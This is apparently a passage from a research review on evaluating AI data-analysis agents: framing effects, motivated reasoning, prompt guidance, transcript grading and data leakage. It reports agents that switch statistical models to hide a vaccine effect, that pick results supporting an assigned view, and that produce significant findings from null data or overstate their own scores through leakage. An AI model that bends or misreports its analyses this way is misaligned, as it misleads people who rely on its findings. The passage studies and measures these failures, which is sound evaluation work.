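Yang calls any change in the conclusion caused by the description alone a framing effect. If the change is in the direction of the agent's beliefs, it is a prior-aligned framing effect. This could come from Bayesian updating, which is a sound way to combine evidence with prior knowledge, or from motivated reasoning, in which the agent selectively searches for, uses or judges evidence to protect the conclusion it favours.

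Bayes' rule shows why two sound analysts can disagree about the same table:

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

Suppose the data are 20 times as probable if the exposure is harmful as if it is harmless, which is a likelihood ratio of 20. An analyst who starts with a 50% belief that alcohol causes the cancer has prior odds of 1, so the posterior odds are 20, a probability of about 95%. If the same analyst gives vaccination a 1% chance of causing it, the prior odds are 1 to 99 and the posterior odds are about 0.2, a probability of about 17%. The analyst should answer "yes" for alcohol and "no" for vaccination, even though the numbers in the data are identical.

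Bayesian updating can therefore explain a gap in the yes-or-no answers. It less easily explains why the odds ratios were also lower on average under the vaccine label for Claude, Gemini and GLM. An odds ratio from a stated model describes the data, so disbelief in the result should affect the agent's conclusion but not the number, unless the agent openly builds its prior into the model.

To look for motivated reasoning, Yang found the first command in each run's transcript that fitted the correct model, which adjusts only for measurements taken before the exposure, and counted the commands that followed. Claude ran an average of 1.1 further commands under the alcohol label and 4.5 under the vaccine label. GLM averaged 1.9 and 4.2. Gemini ran many more under both labels (16.0 and 19.2), while GPT-5.6 Sol ran nearly the same number under each (5.0 and 5.2).

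An agent that stops when it likes the result and keeps going when it doesn't would produce this pattern, but so would a careful scientist, because a surprising result is more likely to come from a mistake and deserves more checks. Which result the agent accepts after checking matters more than how much it checks.

### A version with no true effect

An agent might also choose different models because it has different ideas about how vaccination and alcohol work. For example, it might adjust for doctor visits because it thinks vaccinated people see doctors more often and so receive more diagnoses. The codebook doesn't support this choice well, since it also includes a measure of visits before the exposure, but the choice would be a mistake about causes rather than an attempt to reach a favoured answer.

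Yang's second medical design separates these possibilities. The exposure has no effect, and the correct model finds none, but adjusting for follow-up visits and medication can make the exposure look harmful. The prompt and column names are the same as in the first design. An agent that adjusts for visits because of a belief about vaccinated people should do so in both designs. An agent that adjusts to protect its beliefs should do so when the exposure is vaccination and adjusting hides harm, and when the exposure is alcohol and adjusting makes it look harmful.

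Adjustment can create a false effect if the exposure and the disease both influence the variable. Suppose 100 of 1,000 exposed people and 100 of 1,000 unexposed people fall ill, so there is no effect. Illness makes people visit the clinic more, but the exposure makes them visit less:

| | Exposed | Unexposed |
|---|---|---|
| Ill among frequent visitors | 60 of 150 (40%) | 80 of 440 (18%) |
| Ill among everyone else | 40 of 850 (4.7%) | 20 of 560 (3.6%) |
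| Ill in total | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

The exposure looks harmful in both groups. Exposed people usually visit often only if they are ill, so the frequent visitors among them are an unusually sick group.

The reversed design took 600 further runs, and the correct answer was always "no":

| Agent | "Yes", vaccine | "Yes", Exposure X | "Yes", alcohol | Preferred a post-exposure model, vaccine | Preferred a post-exposure model, alcohol |
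|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 12% | 24% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2% | 26% | 46% | 0% | 12% |
| GLM-5.2 | 18% | 52% | 74% | 0% | 20% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26% | 40% | 32% | 0% | 0% |

The most striking change is in the vaccine runs, where Claude preferred a post-exposure model in 66% of runs when this hid harm and in none when it created harm. For GLM, the figures were 72% and zero. A fixed belief about how vaccinated people use clinics can't explain the difference, because the label and the codebook were the same in both designs.

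Gemini and GLM also reversed direction, as expected under motivated reasoning. In the reversed design, they preferred post-exposure models only under the alcohol label. Claude never did, but it still answered "yes" in 24% of its alcohol runs. Its average odds ratio was nearly the same under every label, so it seems to have interpreted similar estimates differently depending on the label, as a Bayesian might.

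Under the vaccine label, Gemini and GLM never preferred a post-exposure model, yet their average odds ratio was 1.08 rather than 1. An analyst could reasonably treat such a small increase as noise for vaccination and as a faint sign of harm for alcohol.

GPT-5.6 Sol was the least sensitive to the labels overall, but it wasn't the most accurate. Averaged over the three labels, it wrongly answered "yes" in 33% of runs in the reversed design, compared with 12% for Claude. Yang's reading of GPT's transcripts suggests that it often applies a fixed rule whatever the intermediate results. Such a rule can make an agent's answers consistent even when they are wrong.

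### Why the evidence is suggestive

Yang argues that a Bayesian agent would keep the same model for each label in both designs, so the reversal points to motivated reasoning. This assumes that the agent is sure which model is right, but a Bayesian agent that is unsure can reverse too.

Imagine an analyst who is 99% sure that the model without follow-up variables is correct and 99% sure that vaccination doesn't cause throat cancer. In the original design, these beliefs conflict, because that model shows harm. To keep things simple, suppose that exactly one of the two models gives the true answer. The analyst then compares

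$$\underbrace{0.99 \times 0.01}_{\text{baseline model right, vaccine harmful}} \quad \text{with} \quad \underbrace{0.01 \times 0.99}_{\text{post-exposure model right, vaccine harmless}}$$

The two are equal, so the analyst has no reason to prefer either model. In the reversed design, the baseline model shows no harm, and both beliefs favor it. The comparison is now between 0.99 × 0.99 and 0.01 × 0.01, so the analyst almost always chooses the baseline model. Claude's 66% and 0% under the vaccine label closely resemble this pattern.

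The calculation works only if the analyst treats the choice of model as uncertain. The date of a clinic visit is a fact in the codebook, and a surprising odds ratio can't change it. Real analysts do have some reason for doubt, because a codebook can be wrong and an unmeasured confounder can bias a model that looks correct. An honest analyst would report the estimate showing harm and explain why it seems implausible, instead of presenting the other model as the better method. GLM's results fit the calculation less well. An analyst who thinks alcohol is harmful has no reason to prefer a post-exposure model when the baseline model already shows harm, but GLM preferred the post-exposure model in 40% of runs.

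The search results are also weaker than they first appear. Yang correctly predicted which label would lead to more commands in seven of eight comparisons. If each comparison were a coin toss, a result at least that good would occur about 3.5% of the time. But some of the differences are small, such as Claude's 1.65 commands for alcohol and 1.52 for vaccination in the reversed design. The averages also leave out runs in which the agent never fitted the correct model. The label may affect whether an agent fits that model, so comparing only the runs that did can introduce a bias, much as adjusting for follow-up visits does.

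Only the medical task has a reversed design. Yang found the process evidence weaker in the election and geopolitical tasks, where no single choice of variables is clearly wrong.

A test from research on people could separate the explanations better. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, use the fact that a Bayesian should reach the same final belief whatever order the information comes in. Information that creates a motive should have more influence when people learn it before they see the evidence, because it can then affect how they process that evidence.

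An evaluator could adapt this by telling some agents at the start that the exposure is vaccination, and telling others only after they have analysed it as "Exposure X" and recorded their preferred model. Both groups could then revise their answers. If the agents combined the same information by Bayesian updating, their final answers should match on average. If those who knew the label from the start ended up further from the estimate showing harm, the label must have affected their analysis in a way that Bayesian updating doesn't explain. Language models can be sensitive to order for other reasons, so the test would also need some neutral information given early to some agents and late to others.

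### What the sandbox and the synthetic data contribute

The closed sandbox rules out some other explanations for the gap between labels, such as different web searches or copying between runs. The freedom to choose a method also contributes to the gap, which narrowed but didn't close when Yang gave GLM more guidance.

The model still has its prior knowledge, and comparing results across labels shows how that knowledge influences them. The label "Exposure X" is a rough baseline, although an unnamed exposure in a safety study may itself suggest harm.

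Yang used synthetic data to give three exposures exactly the same numbers and to know the true effect. No set of real records could do both. However, an effect built into synthetic data can be false in the real world. Yang's answer key treats vaccination as a cause of throat cancer, so an agent that correctly doubts this is marked wrong.

The same numbers can also be stronger evidence under one label than under another. The people in the records entered the study between 2021 and 2024. Cancers usually take years to develop, so a vaccine would have to act implausibly fast. People who drink regularly, however, may have done so for decades. A good epidemiologist would therefore trust the same odds ratio less for vaccination than for drinking, even with no general opinion about vaccines.

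The answer format widens the gap further. In the medical task, the agent must choose "yes" or "no", and the election prompt explicitly rules out "cannot determine". An agent that found an odds ratio of 1.85 for vaccination but wasn't convinced had to give the same "no" as one that found no effect. Agents also report their confidence, but the yes-or-no rates don't reflect it.

### When an agent should use what it knows

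If a doctor asks an agent whether a vaccine is safe, the agent should draw on everything it knows, and one odd dataset shouldn't outweigh years of research. If the doctor asks what this dataset shows, the agent should report the estimate from the best available model and keep its doubts separate. Yang points out that people often delegate an analysis to learn what the data show. They may not know that the agent has a prior, or may assume that it has a different one.

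Mixing the two can also mislead anyone who combines several reports. The analyst above gives the harmful effect a 1% chance. If separate agents with the same prior each analyse one of three independent datasets, and each dataset has a likelihood ratio of 20, every agent arrives at 17% and answers "no". The combined likelihood ratio is 20³ = 8,000, which raises the probability from 1% to almost 99%. But a reader who sees three negative answers will feel reassured, because every agent has counted the same prior again. If each had reported its estimate and likelihood ratio, the reader could have combined the results properly.

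Yang's medical prompt is worded loosely enough that an agent can reasonably use its prior knowledge when it answers "yes" or "no". It is much harder to defend an agent that changes its statistical model to suit that knowledge without saying so.

### Agents with an assigned viewpoint

Yang doesn't assign the agents an opinion. Other researchers do, which makes the source of the bias clear but changes what the experiment measures. Little and Nunnari's results for people suggest this difference matters. When people only evaluated a policy, learning early which party supported it had no extra effect. When they had to argue for or against it, knowing their side in advance increased the difference in support between the two sides from about 7% to nearly 12%. An agent with an assigned viewpoint may be closer to someone who has to argue a case.

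In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents opposing beliefs on four questions, including whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. They assigned 20 agents to each viewpoint on each question. Each agent received a short paragraph stating its belief, but also an instruction to analyse the data rigorously. It fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 to report.

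On immigration, the two sides' average estimates differed by 0.020, which was 72% of the gap between human research teams with opposing views who had analysed the same survey. Across all four questions, an AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the reports. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures between countries and years to remove any real relationship, the two sides' averages still differed by 0.008.

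Their design shows how agents explored models separately from how they chose a final result. In the first round, agents with opposite views got nearly the same results. Their results diverged over the later rounds as they tried different models, and at the end they tended to pick a result that supported their view. For example, after similar negative estimates, an anti-immigration agent treated them as evidence, while a pro-immigration agent attributed them to differences between countries and added controls. These agents had to fit 100 models, which gave their results a lot of opportunity to diverge, whereas Yang's agents decided for themselves when to stop.

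The effect seems to depend heavily on the model. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) repeated the immigration experiment after rebuilding its published data file, which had assigned some respondents to the wrong country. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model that Miao and colleagues used, 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents found a significant effect in the direction of their assigned view. No agent did so with the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna.

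Newer agents can ignore an assigned opinion and still choose their analyses based on the results, searching for whatever the user seems to want. Gunsilius and colleagues also gave GPT-6-Luna simulated trials in which the treatment had no effect on anything, and asked for one "compelling, defensible finding". It reported a significant result in 97 of 99 datasets. Yang's agents run on older models, so their percentages may not apply to current agents.

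In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran almost 5,000 analyses of three datasets, on red cards in football, AI assistance for programmers, and television news and political views. Some prompts described the hypothesis as plausible or implausible, and others told the agent to look for support for it. The description alone changed the conclusions only modestly. The share of agents that found support differed by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset, between those told the hypothesis was implausible and those given the strongest instruction to confirm it.

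Yang's gaps of 70 to 88 points are even larger, though the prompts contain neither an opinion nor a request to confirm one. One possible reason is that the associations a model learned with the word "vaccination" affect its answer more than a sentence calling a hypothesis plausible. Another is that Yang built the medical data so that one choice could change the answer, while Bertran and colleagues used real datasets that were not built this way.

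Some models without an assigned viewpoint show no such human-like bias. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) repeated four studies of political reasoning and found that the models didn't behave as people are expected to. Yang suggests that models in such studies had little choice over how to analyse the evidence. This would fit the medical results, where much of the difference between labels came from decisions that a model answering survey questions never has to make. The two sets of results don't contradict each other, because Pate and colleagues also tried to change the models' motives, while Yang changed the data's stated subject and relied on beliefs the models already had.

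## How much guidance the agent gets

An agent can choose an analysis that suits its expectations only if the evaluator leaves that choice open. In every test, the evaluator leaves some choices to the agent and settles others through the prompt, the codebook or the tools. The score measures less of the agent's own judgement when the evaluator settles more of these choices.

### The parts of guidance

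An evaluator can supply any of these parts without the others:

| What the evaluator supplies | Example | What the test then measures less |
|---|---|---|
| The quantity to estimate | A sentence that asks for the total causal effect | Working out what the question means |
| The meaning and timing of variables | A codebook | Noticing how and when someone measured each column |
| A method | An expert's step-by-step plan | Choosing an analysis |
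| Warnings about bad answers | Advice against predicting the same value for every case | Recognising a worthless answer |
| Feedback during the run | A format checker, a review or a user's correction | Finding one's own mistakes |
| Permission to say the data cannot decide | A "not testable" option | Objecting without an invitation |

An unguided test measures both how well an agent chooses an analysis and how well it carries one out. An agent that picks a sound analysis 60% of the time and carries it out correctly 90% of the time would pass 54% of unguided tasks, and so would an agent with the two percentages reversed. If the evaluator names the analysis, the first agent would pass about 90% and the second about 60%, so running the test with and without the analysis named shows which skill is weaker. The calculation is rough, because an agent may be better at carrying out a method it would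 have picked itself.

### Two clarifications for GLM-5.2

Yang wrote two more versions of the medical task in which the exposure is harmful, keeping the numbers in the data the same, and ran them with GLM-5.2, the agent whose answers had differed most between alcohol and vaccination. The first adds one sentence to the prompt, naming the target as "the total causal effect of the exposure on disease incidence", which gives the agent a reason not to adjust for the follow-up visits. The second keeps that sentence and states more explicitly in the codebook that the follow-up visits and medication came after the exposure.

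| GLM-5.2 | Original task | Target quantity stated | Timing also made clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes", alcohol | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| "Yes", vaccine | 12% | 28% | 46% |
| Gap in average odds ratio between the two labels | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.15 |

If each percentage comes from 50 runs, as in the main experiment, either step alone is barely too large to be chance, but the full rise from 12% to 46% is much too large to be chance.

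The gap in odds ratios shrank by 63%, while the gap in "yes" answers shrank by only 39%, from 88 points to 54. The guidance seems to have corrected GLM's estimates more than its conclusions. Both additions concern the analysis, and neither specifies how large or certain an effect must be to count as a "yes".

The second version also changes the outcome from a cancer diagnosis recorded during the observation period to simply cancer. More visits can mean more diagnoses, which gives an analyst an argument for adjusting for visits. The new wording weakens that argument, so we can't tell how much of the rise from 28% to 46% came from the clearer timing.

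### An expert plan that didn't help

*HEP-Ex-Bench* tested guidance on a larger scale, with three prompts for each of its four physics tasks. For the Higgs mass, the shortest prompt specifies what to measure and which file describes the data. The second adds physics context, such as the possible range of the mass, the main sources of background events, and a published measurement to consult. The third adds an eight-step expert plan, from selecting collisions to checking the final statistical model.

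On average, the five leading models did no better on any task with the plan than with the physics context alone. On the Higgs mass task, they scored highest with the shortest prompt.

This differs from Yang's result partly because even agents with the shortest physics prompt already had a lot of guidance. That prompt names the quantities to estimate, and every agent also received a file of requirements, which lists the kinds of uncertainty its model can include, and a script that ran its pipeline and checked the output format. Yang's first addition settled what the question meant, whereas the physics plan mostly describes methods that agents could find themselves, since they had web access during development.

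Agents also fail at the tasks in different ways. Yang designed the medical data so that one analysis choice could hide the effect, and a single sentence of guidance can correct that choice. In a physics pipeline, an agent can lose marks at any of dozens of steps, and it may calibrate the detector badly even if it knows that it should calibrate it. Three sessions of Claude Opus 5.5 given the same prompt for the Higgs mass task scored between 8% and 89% of the expert reference.

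Such large variation could also hide a real benefit. Each average for the five leading models covers 15 sessions per prompt and task. If scores have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the difference between two prompts has a standard error of about 11 points, so the experiment could easily miss a 10-point gain. Novák and colleagues describe their prompts as basic guidance and leave more elaborate frameworks for later work. Their results are evidence against a large benefit from this plan, but not against expert guidance in general.

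### Human teams and 150 agents

Studies of human researchers show how much an open question leaves to the analyst. In a many-analyst study, independent teams test the same hypothesis on the same data. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) summarises three such studies. Twenty-nine teams with one football dataset disagreed about the size and significance of an effect, and 73 teams studying immigration and support for social policy disagreed even about the direction of the effect. When 164 finance teams tested six hypotheses about a market, the spread of their estimates was about as large as the statistical uncertainty within a single analysis.

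The finance study took 343 researchers the equivalent of 27 years of work. Gao and Xiao repeated its design with 150 Claude Code agents in about 25 hours, for $1,558. The agents analysed ten years of trades in a fund that tracks the S&P 500. They worked in isolated containers with read-only data, because in trial runs without isolation some agents had found and copied other agents' work.

The agents also disagreed, though they used a narrower range of methods than people do. For a hypothesis about the yearly change in trading volume, the middle half of the agents' estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points, and 95% of the variation came from whether an agent measured volume in dollars or shares. Among agents that used the same unit, the middle half spanned at most 0.25 points. A prompt that named the unit would have removed nearly all of this disagreement. But for another hypothesis, about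 trading costs, the most influential choice explained only 14% of the variation, so no single clarification would have removed much of the disagreement.

Gao and Xiao then gave the agents two kinds of feedback. Written reviews by other AI agents hardly changed the spread. Seeing the five top-rated reports reduced it sharply, but mostly because agents imitated those reports instead of reconsidering their own analyses. Agreement reached this way is weak evidence that the agents found the right answer.

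### Reproducing 72 coefficients

Alizadeh and colleagues varied the amount of guidance step by step when they asked agents to reproduce the 72 coefficients from the immigration study. Claude Code ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex on GPT-5.5, and there were five levels of information:

1. The research question, with instructions for building the variables
2. A description of the statistical model as well
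3. The published results table as well
4. The original analysis code as well
5. The complete published materials, with web access

At the first level, Claude Code got both the direction and the significance of the effect right for 69% of the coefficients, and Codex for 78%. With a description of the statistical model, these figures rose to 93% and 98%. Even with that description, Claude Code matched the published odds ratio to three decimal places in only 17% of cases, and Codex in 58%. With the original code, both agents matched everything exactly.

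Alizadeh and colleagues traced many of the remaining errors to four decisions that appeared in the original code but not in the paper or its supplement. One was how to treat the value 999,996 in the income column, which marks people who didn't answer. A careful analyst should notice that this isn't a real income, but could reasonably either drop those people or estimate their incomes. Choices like these changed the number of people in an analysis by up to about 1,000. A test that accepted only the exact published numbers would therefore penalise agents for not guessing undocumented decisions.

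The first three levels resemble an ordinary closed test, and their results depend heavily on the scoring rule. An evaluator who scores direction and significance would conclude that the agents need little more than a description of the model, while one who scores exact values would conclude that they need the code.

### Forty runs on an open question

In a second experiment, the same agents designed their own tests of whether immigration reduces support for social policy. Each agent had 20 runs and used the same international survey as the 73 human teams. Alizadeh and colleagues compared the agents' statistical models with those of 20 randomly chosen teams. The agents could search the web, so the test was not closed, but the prompt told them not to consult published results.

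| | 20 human teams | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models fitted | 342 | 1,058 | 359 |
| Significant negative effect | 22% | 19% | 23% |
| No significant effect | 59% | 77% | 61% |
| Significant positive effect | 19% | 4% | 16% |
| Median similarity of two models in the group | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.70 |

The percentages give every team or run equal weight, however many models it fitted. Similarity is the number of analytic choices two models share, divided by the number that appear in either one. If $A$ and $B$ are the two sets of choices, it is

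$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that Codex matches the diversity of the human teams and that Claude Code exceeds it. This is true of the number of statistical models, but Codex's models are much more alike than the human teams' models. Claude Code's models are about as varied as the human ones, but they produced far fewer significant positive estimates. Counting models can also overstate diversity, since about a third of Claude Code's models are identical to another of its models on every recorded choice.

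The agents also regularly made choices that the human teams did not. An analyst can measure immigration by the number of immigrants already in a country or by the number who arrive. Claude Code's main analysis usually put both measures in one regression, which estimates the effect of each while holding the other constant. None of the 342 human models did this. The prompt called for an estimate for each measure but did not specify whether to hold the other constant, so a more precise description of the quantity to estimate could have removed this ambiguity.

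Despite these differences, the final verdicts were similar. Eight of 72 human teams concluded that the data supported the hypothesis, compared with two of Claude Code's 20 runs and three of Codex's.

Bertran and colleagues gave their agents a more precise target. They named the hypothesis, the dataset and the main quantity to estimate in the prompt, and left data cleaning, control variables and the statistical method to the agent. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), the results still varied about as much as those in human many-analyst studies. Naming the quantity can therefore remove a lot of disagreement, as it would have for trading volume, or leave most of it.

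An evaluator can also list the allowed options without choosing among them. *ForkSCOPE* points out that Miao and colleagues gave their agents example models that varied along seven fixed types of choice. Agents with opposite assigned beliefs still reached different results. A fixed list can also miss choices that matter. Bertran and colleagues found that about a third of the 1,120 analytic decisions in their runs did not fit the categories they had prepared.

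### Turning estimates into a verdict

Alizadeh and colleagues repeated the open experiment with two altered prompts, one of which told the agent that it was a researcher who believes immigration strongly reduces support for social policy. With this prompt, the average estimates barely changed. "Support" verdicts rose only from two to five of 20 for Claude Code and from three to four of 20 for Codex, increases that could easily be due to chance.

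In the other version, the agent was told to explore defensible methods and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code's "support" verdicts rose from two to 18 of 20, while Codex's rose from three to five. The share of Claude Code's estimates that were significantly negative rose only from 19% to 26%, so the instruction mainly changed how Claude Code interpreted its results.

Missing decision rules can't explain most of Claude Code's change, although Alizadeh and colleagues largely attribute it to them. A decision rule sets in advance which results will count as support, for example that at least four of six estimates must be negative and significant. Eleven of the original 20 plans contained such a rule, but only eight did after the new instruction. The 12 runs without a rule can account for at most 12 of the 18 "support" verdicts, so at least six came from runs with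 one. In the original version, no run with a rule reached that verdict.

This suggests that the evaluator should write the rule instead of the agent. A prompt could say that the answer is "yes" only if the 95% interval of the main estimate lies entirely above an odds ratio of 1. An agent could still choose a statistical model because it gives a particular verdict, but it could no longer give a verdict that doesn't match its reported estimate. Using the same rule in Yang's task would show how much of GLM's remaining gap came from how it interpreted the estimates.

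### Hints in unguided prompts

Yang describes the main runs as unguided, but the required answer format suggests a method. The agent must report an adjusted odds ratio, which points it towards logistic regression with control variables, and say whether the effect is harmful, protective or null. The election prompt gives more guidance by mentioning an allegation that someone inflated the winner's total in centrally counted results. The agent therefore knows where to look for fraud, and the data include a column for the share of votes counted centrally.

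These hints are the same under every label, so they can't by themselves explain why an agent answers differently for alcohol and vaccination. They matter more for claims about skill, because an agent that compares centrally counted votes with the rest may be following the prompt rather than discovering a useful comparison itself.

The immigration prompt also contains strong hints. Agents learn from it that an earlier study found no general effect, and they are asked to test whether that finding holds up. The human teams had reproduced the same study, so the comparison with them is still fair, but we can't tell how many agents would have concluded "lack of support" without knowing the earlier result. The prompt does let agents answer that the hypothesis is not testable. Bertran and colleagues instead count inconclusive evidence as "not supported", so that verdict covers both evidence against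 a hypothesis and a lack of evidence either way. Including an answer like "not testable" in the prompt can change the results a great deal, as Zhang and Li found when they added "insufficient data" to the single-cell questions.

Avanesyan and colleagues tell every agent in StemBench not to rely on constant predictions or predictions that ignore the data when the scoring rewards differences between cases. On several tasks, this warning steers agents away from answers that would score close to the baseline. In the same prompt, they tell agents to find the largest uncertainty in their current method and then try a substantially different approach. This is good advice for an analyst, but StemBench therefore doesn't show whether agents would check their work this way unprompted. The warning could also mislead agents on a task where the data contain no useful signal, because predicting the average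 for everyone may then be the best honest answer.

An evaluator could measure the effect of such hints with a few extra runs, for instance by removing the warning and counting how many agents submit a constant prediction.

### Guidance from a simulated user

Real users often give guidance in stages, after they have seen the first results. *IDA-Bench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) imitates this with a second language model that plays the user. Its 25 prediction tasks come from recent Kaggle notebooks. For each task, the simulated user has a script with the goal, background on the data, and six to ten insights from the original notebook, such as how to build a useful variable. The simulated user reveals these step by step, answers questions, and corrects the agent when its actions contradict the script. The agent works in a sandbox with read-only data and passes if its predictions are at least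 as good as the notebook's.

The best agents passed 10 of the 25 tasks (40%). They ran on models from early 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current agents, but their failures are still informative. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often went ahead before the user had shared everything, and in one case it rejected a recommendation and submitted results from an earlier model. It averaged about five exchanges with the user per task. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 18 because it kept asking for approval, and it sometimes failed after reaching the limit of 30. Ordinary unguided tests can't reveal either habit because they have no user for the agent to interact with.

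The pass mark doesn't directly measure whether an agent follows instructions, because an agent can pass while ignoring the user if its own method predicts well, or fail because it followed poor advice. The guidance also differs between runs, since the simulated user reacts to what the agent does and words its replies differently each time. Li and colleagues tried adding another model to check the user's messages, which may make the guidance more consistent but adds another source of error.

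Yang notes that a knowledgeable user might catch a biased analysis by challenging it. To test this, a simulated user could respond to the agent's first answer by asking whether the clinic visits came before or after the exposure. In other runs, the user should challenge an agent that has correctly left the visits out. An agent that changes its model in both cases is giving way to the user, while one that changes only the wrong model is using the question to check its work.

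## Reading the agent's steps and judging them

Extra runs with different prompts, labels or data cost money, so many evaluators start with the transcript of a run they already have. Reading it works well for finding mistakes in an analysis, but much less well for finding out why the agent gave its answer.

### What a transcript contains

A reader can use a transcript like those in Yang's study to check which files the agent opened, which variables it adjusted for and what each regression returned.

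The log contains less information about how the agent made its choices than about what it did. If the provider hides the reasoning text, an agent that considered adjusting for clinic visits and rejected the idea leaves the same commands as one that never thought of it. The log also doesn't record what caused the final choice. If an agent fits two models, gets odds ratios of 1.85 and 1.1, and reports the second, it may explain why, but that explanation is also model output, possibly generated after the model had settled on the answer.

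Some mistakes leave no sign of an error in the transcript. *AdaPRA* (2026), which describes a system that supervises data-science agents as they work, gives the example of a wrong file path that made every test recording load as silence. The agent's program then labelled every recording "unknown". Anyone who opened the file of predictions would have seen the same label in every row, so evaluators should keep the output files as well as the transcript.

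In other cases, the transcript contains the right answer but the submission doesn't. A final score can't distinguish these cases from those in which the agent never found the answer. For *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), annotators studied 790 wrong values that data agents had reported. The right value appeared in the tool output in 32% of cases where the agent investigated at length, compared with 13% where it answered prematurely. Most wrong values came from using the wrong part of the data or misreading outside evidence, and few came from arithmetic.

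### Counting models and rebuilding specifications

An analyst who fits many models has more chances to find a striking result by luck. If 20 independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

Models fitted to the same data aren't independent, so the real figure is usually lower. But a reader who learns from the transcript that an agent fitted 20 models should be more cautious about the one it reported. Counting models is better than counting commands, because an agent can fit 50 models with a single loop.

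Evaluators can also rebuild each specification from the code by listing the outcome, the type of model and the variables it adjusts for. In Yang's medical task, a short program could find every regression and check whether it includes the follow-up visits. This doesn't rely on the agent's own description of its method, but it gets harder when the agent combines variables first, because a column called "risk_score" could include the follow-up visits.

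Other errors take expert judgement to identify. Nie and colleagues sorted failed DSGym transcripts by hand, 50 for each model and type of task. On the scientific tasks, more than 80% of the failures came from poor knowledge of the field, such as misinterpreting a concept or misusing a specialised library. They read only failed runs, so these figures don't show how often successful runs contain the same errors.

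### Grading the intermediate results

An evaluator can grade part of the process without reading the transcript by asking for intermediate results. *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) did this with 20 published biology studies. Agents received the raw data and a description of the original methods, and had to produce 138 files in total. One file might be a table of gene counts, and another might use that table to list the genes that differ between two groups.

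A program compares each file with the published version. For a table of gene counts, the score is

$$\text{score} = F_{\mathrm{rows}} \times F_{\mathrm{columns}} \times C$$

The two $F$ terms measure how well the agent recovered the right genes and samples, with penalties for missing and extra ones. $C$ measures how closely the values agree, including their scale. A file passes at 0.80, which is strict because the three parts are multiplied, so a file that scores 0.92 on each part gets 0.78 and fails.

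Koch and colleagues set the pass threshold at 0.80 after experts rated 25 files. This was the average score of the files that the experts considered accurate enough to preserve the biological meaning. Unless those files all scored the same, some of them fell below the threshold, so the pass rates may be too low. The best model, GPT 5.6 Sol, had a pass rate of 48%.

Across all 13 models, agents passed 30% of the files that came directly from raw data, 44% of those two steps away, and 24% of those further along. The pass rate rose at the second step, although it should have fallen if errors only accumulated. The files at each stage differ in difficulty, though, and a small inaccuracy in a table of counts may not change which genes stand out later.

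This kind of grading requires the evaluator to prescribe the method, because a valid alternative could produce a different file and fail. BixBench3 therefore tests how well agents carry out an analysis, not whether they can choose one. The grading can also penalise small formatting mistakes heavily. Claude Opus 5 came seventh, largely because it broke the format rules on three tasks, for instance by renaming columns. Without those tasks, it came second, scoring 0.455 to GPT 5.6 Sol's 0.458.

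Koch and colleagues also had GPT 5.5 read a shortened record of each run and label up to ten kinds of failure, such as using the wrong method, analysing only some of the samples or inventing placeholder values. These labels don't affect the score. Models with more labels had lower scores (rank correlation −0.92), but this is weak evidence that the labels are accurate. GPT 5.5 could see the numerical grades, which may have led it to label more failures in low-scoring runs. It also labelled fewer wrongly configured methods among the lowest-scoring runs, probably because many of those runs never got far enough to configure one. A run with few configuration labels may therefore be worse than one with several.

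### Good scores from bad methods

Some mistakes in method raise the agent's score. One of the most common is data leakage inside the analysis, where the predictive model the agent builds uses information that would not be available when someone needs the prediction. The agent can make this mistake even in a sealed sandbox, using only permitted files.

Suppose a hospital wants to predict, on the day of admission, which patients will die during their stay. Its table of past patients includes the length of each stay, which is closely related to who died, so a model that uses it makes more accurate predictions for those patients. But nobody knows on the day of admission how long a new patient will stay, so the hospital can't use the model as intended.

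*LeakBench* (2026) tested agents on clinical predictions of this kind, using records of 430,731 real hospital admissions. Agents chose length of stay, late laboratory results and procedures as predictors. The agents with the highest apparent scores were the ones that failed the check for leakage. In one comparison on data from several hospitals, a measure of how well the model picks out rare cases was 0.28 with the leak and 0.14 without it.

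An agent can cause leakage without intending to cheat. *LeakBench* also used an ordinary selection procedure that adds variables according to how much they improve the predictions, and it picked every leaking variable in all ten repetitions. Four locally run language models also leaked, whether or not the prompt pressed them for accuracy. They passed between 67% and 83% of the checks but failed the decisive one, so a judge who averaged a checklist could have given them a fairly good score.

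*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) found a similar link between broken rules and high scores in 312 runs by coding agents. In five runs, the agent trained on a labelled file meant only for evaluation, and in five others it calculated features from the whole batch of records it was supposed to score. The seven highest scores came from these ten runs. Some of the improvement may be real, because more labelled data can produce a better model. Removing the ten runs hardly changed the average differences between agents but lowered the best score from 0.829 to 0.770. Leakage therefore matters most when someone runs an agent many times and keeps the best result.

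In other cases, the leak inflates only the agent's own estimate of its performance. The agents in *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (2026) predicted outcomes measured over 20 days. If one outcome starts five days after another, the two share 15 of their 20 days. An agent that trains its model on one and tests it on the other is testing mostly on days the model has already seen. In 26 of the 28 runs where agents tested their models on randomly chosen periods, they claimed a score more than 0.2 above the one the evaluator gave them. When the prompt required a gap between training and test periods, no agent overstated its score by more than 0.049. Several agents running Claude Opus and Fable noticed the problem without that instruction.

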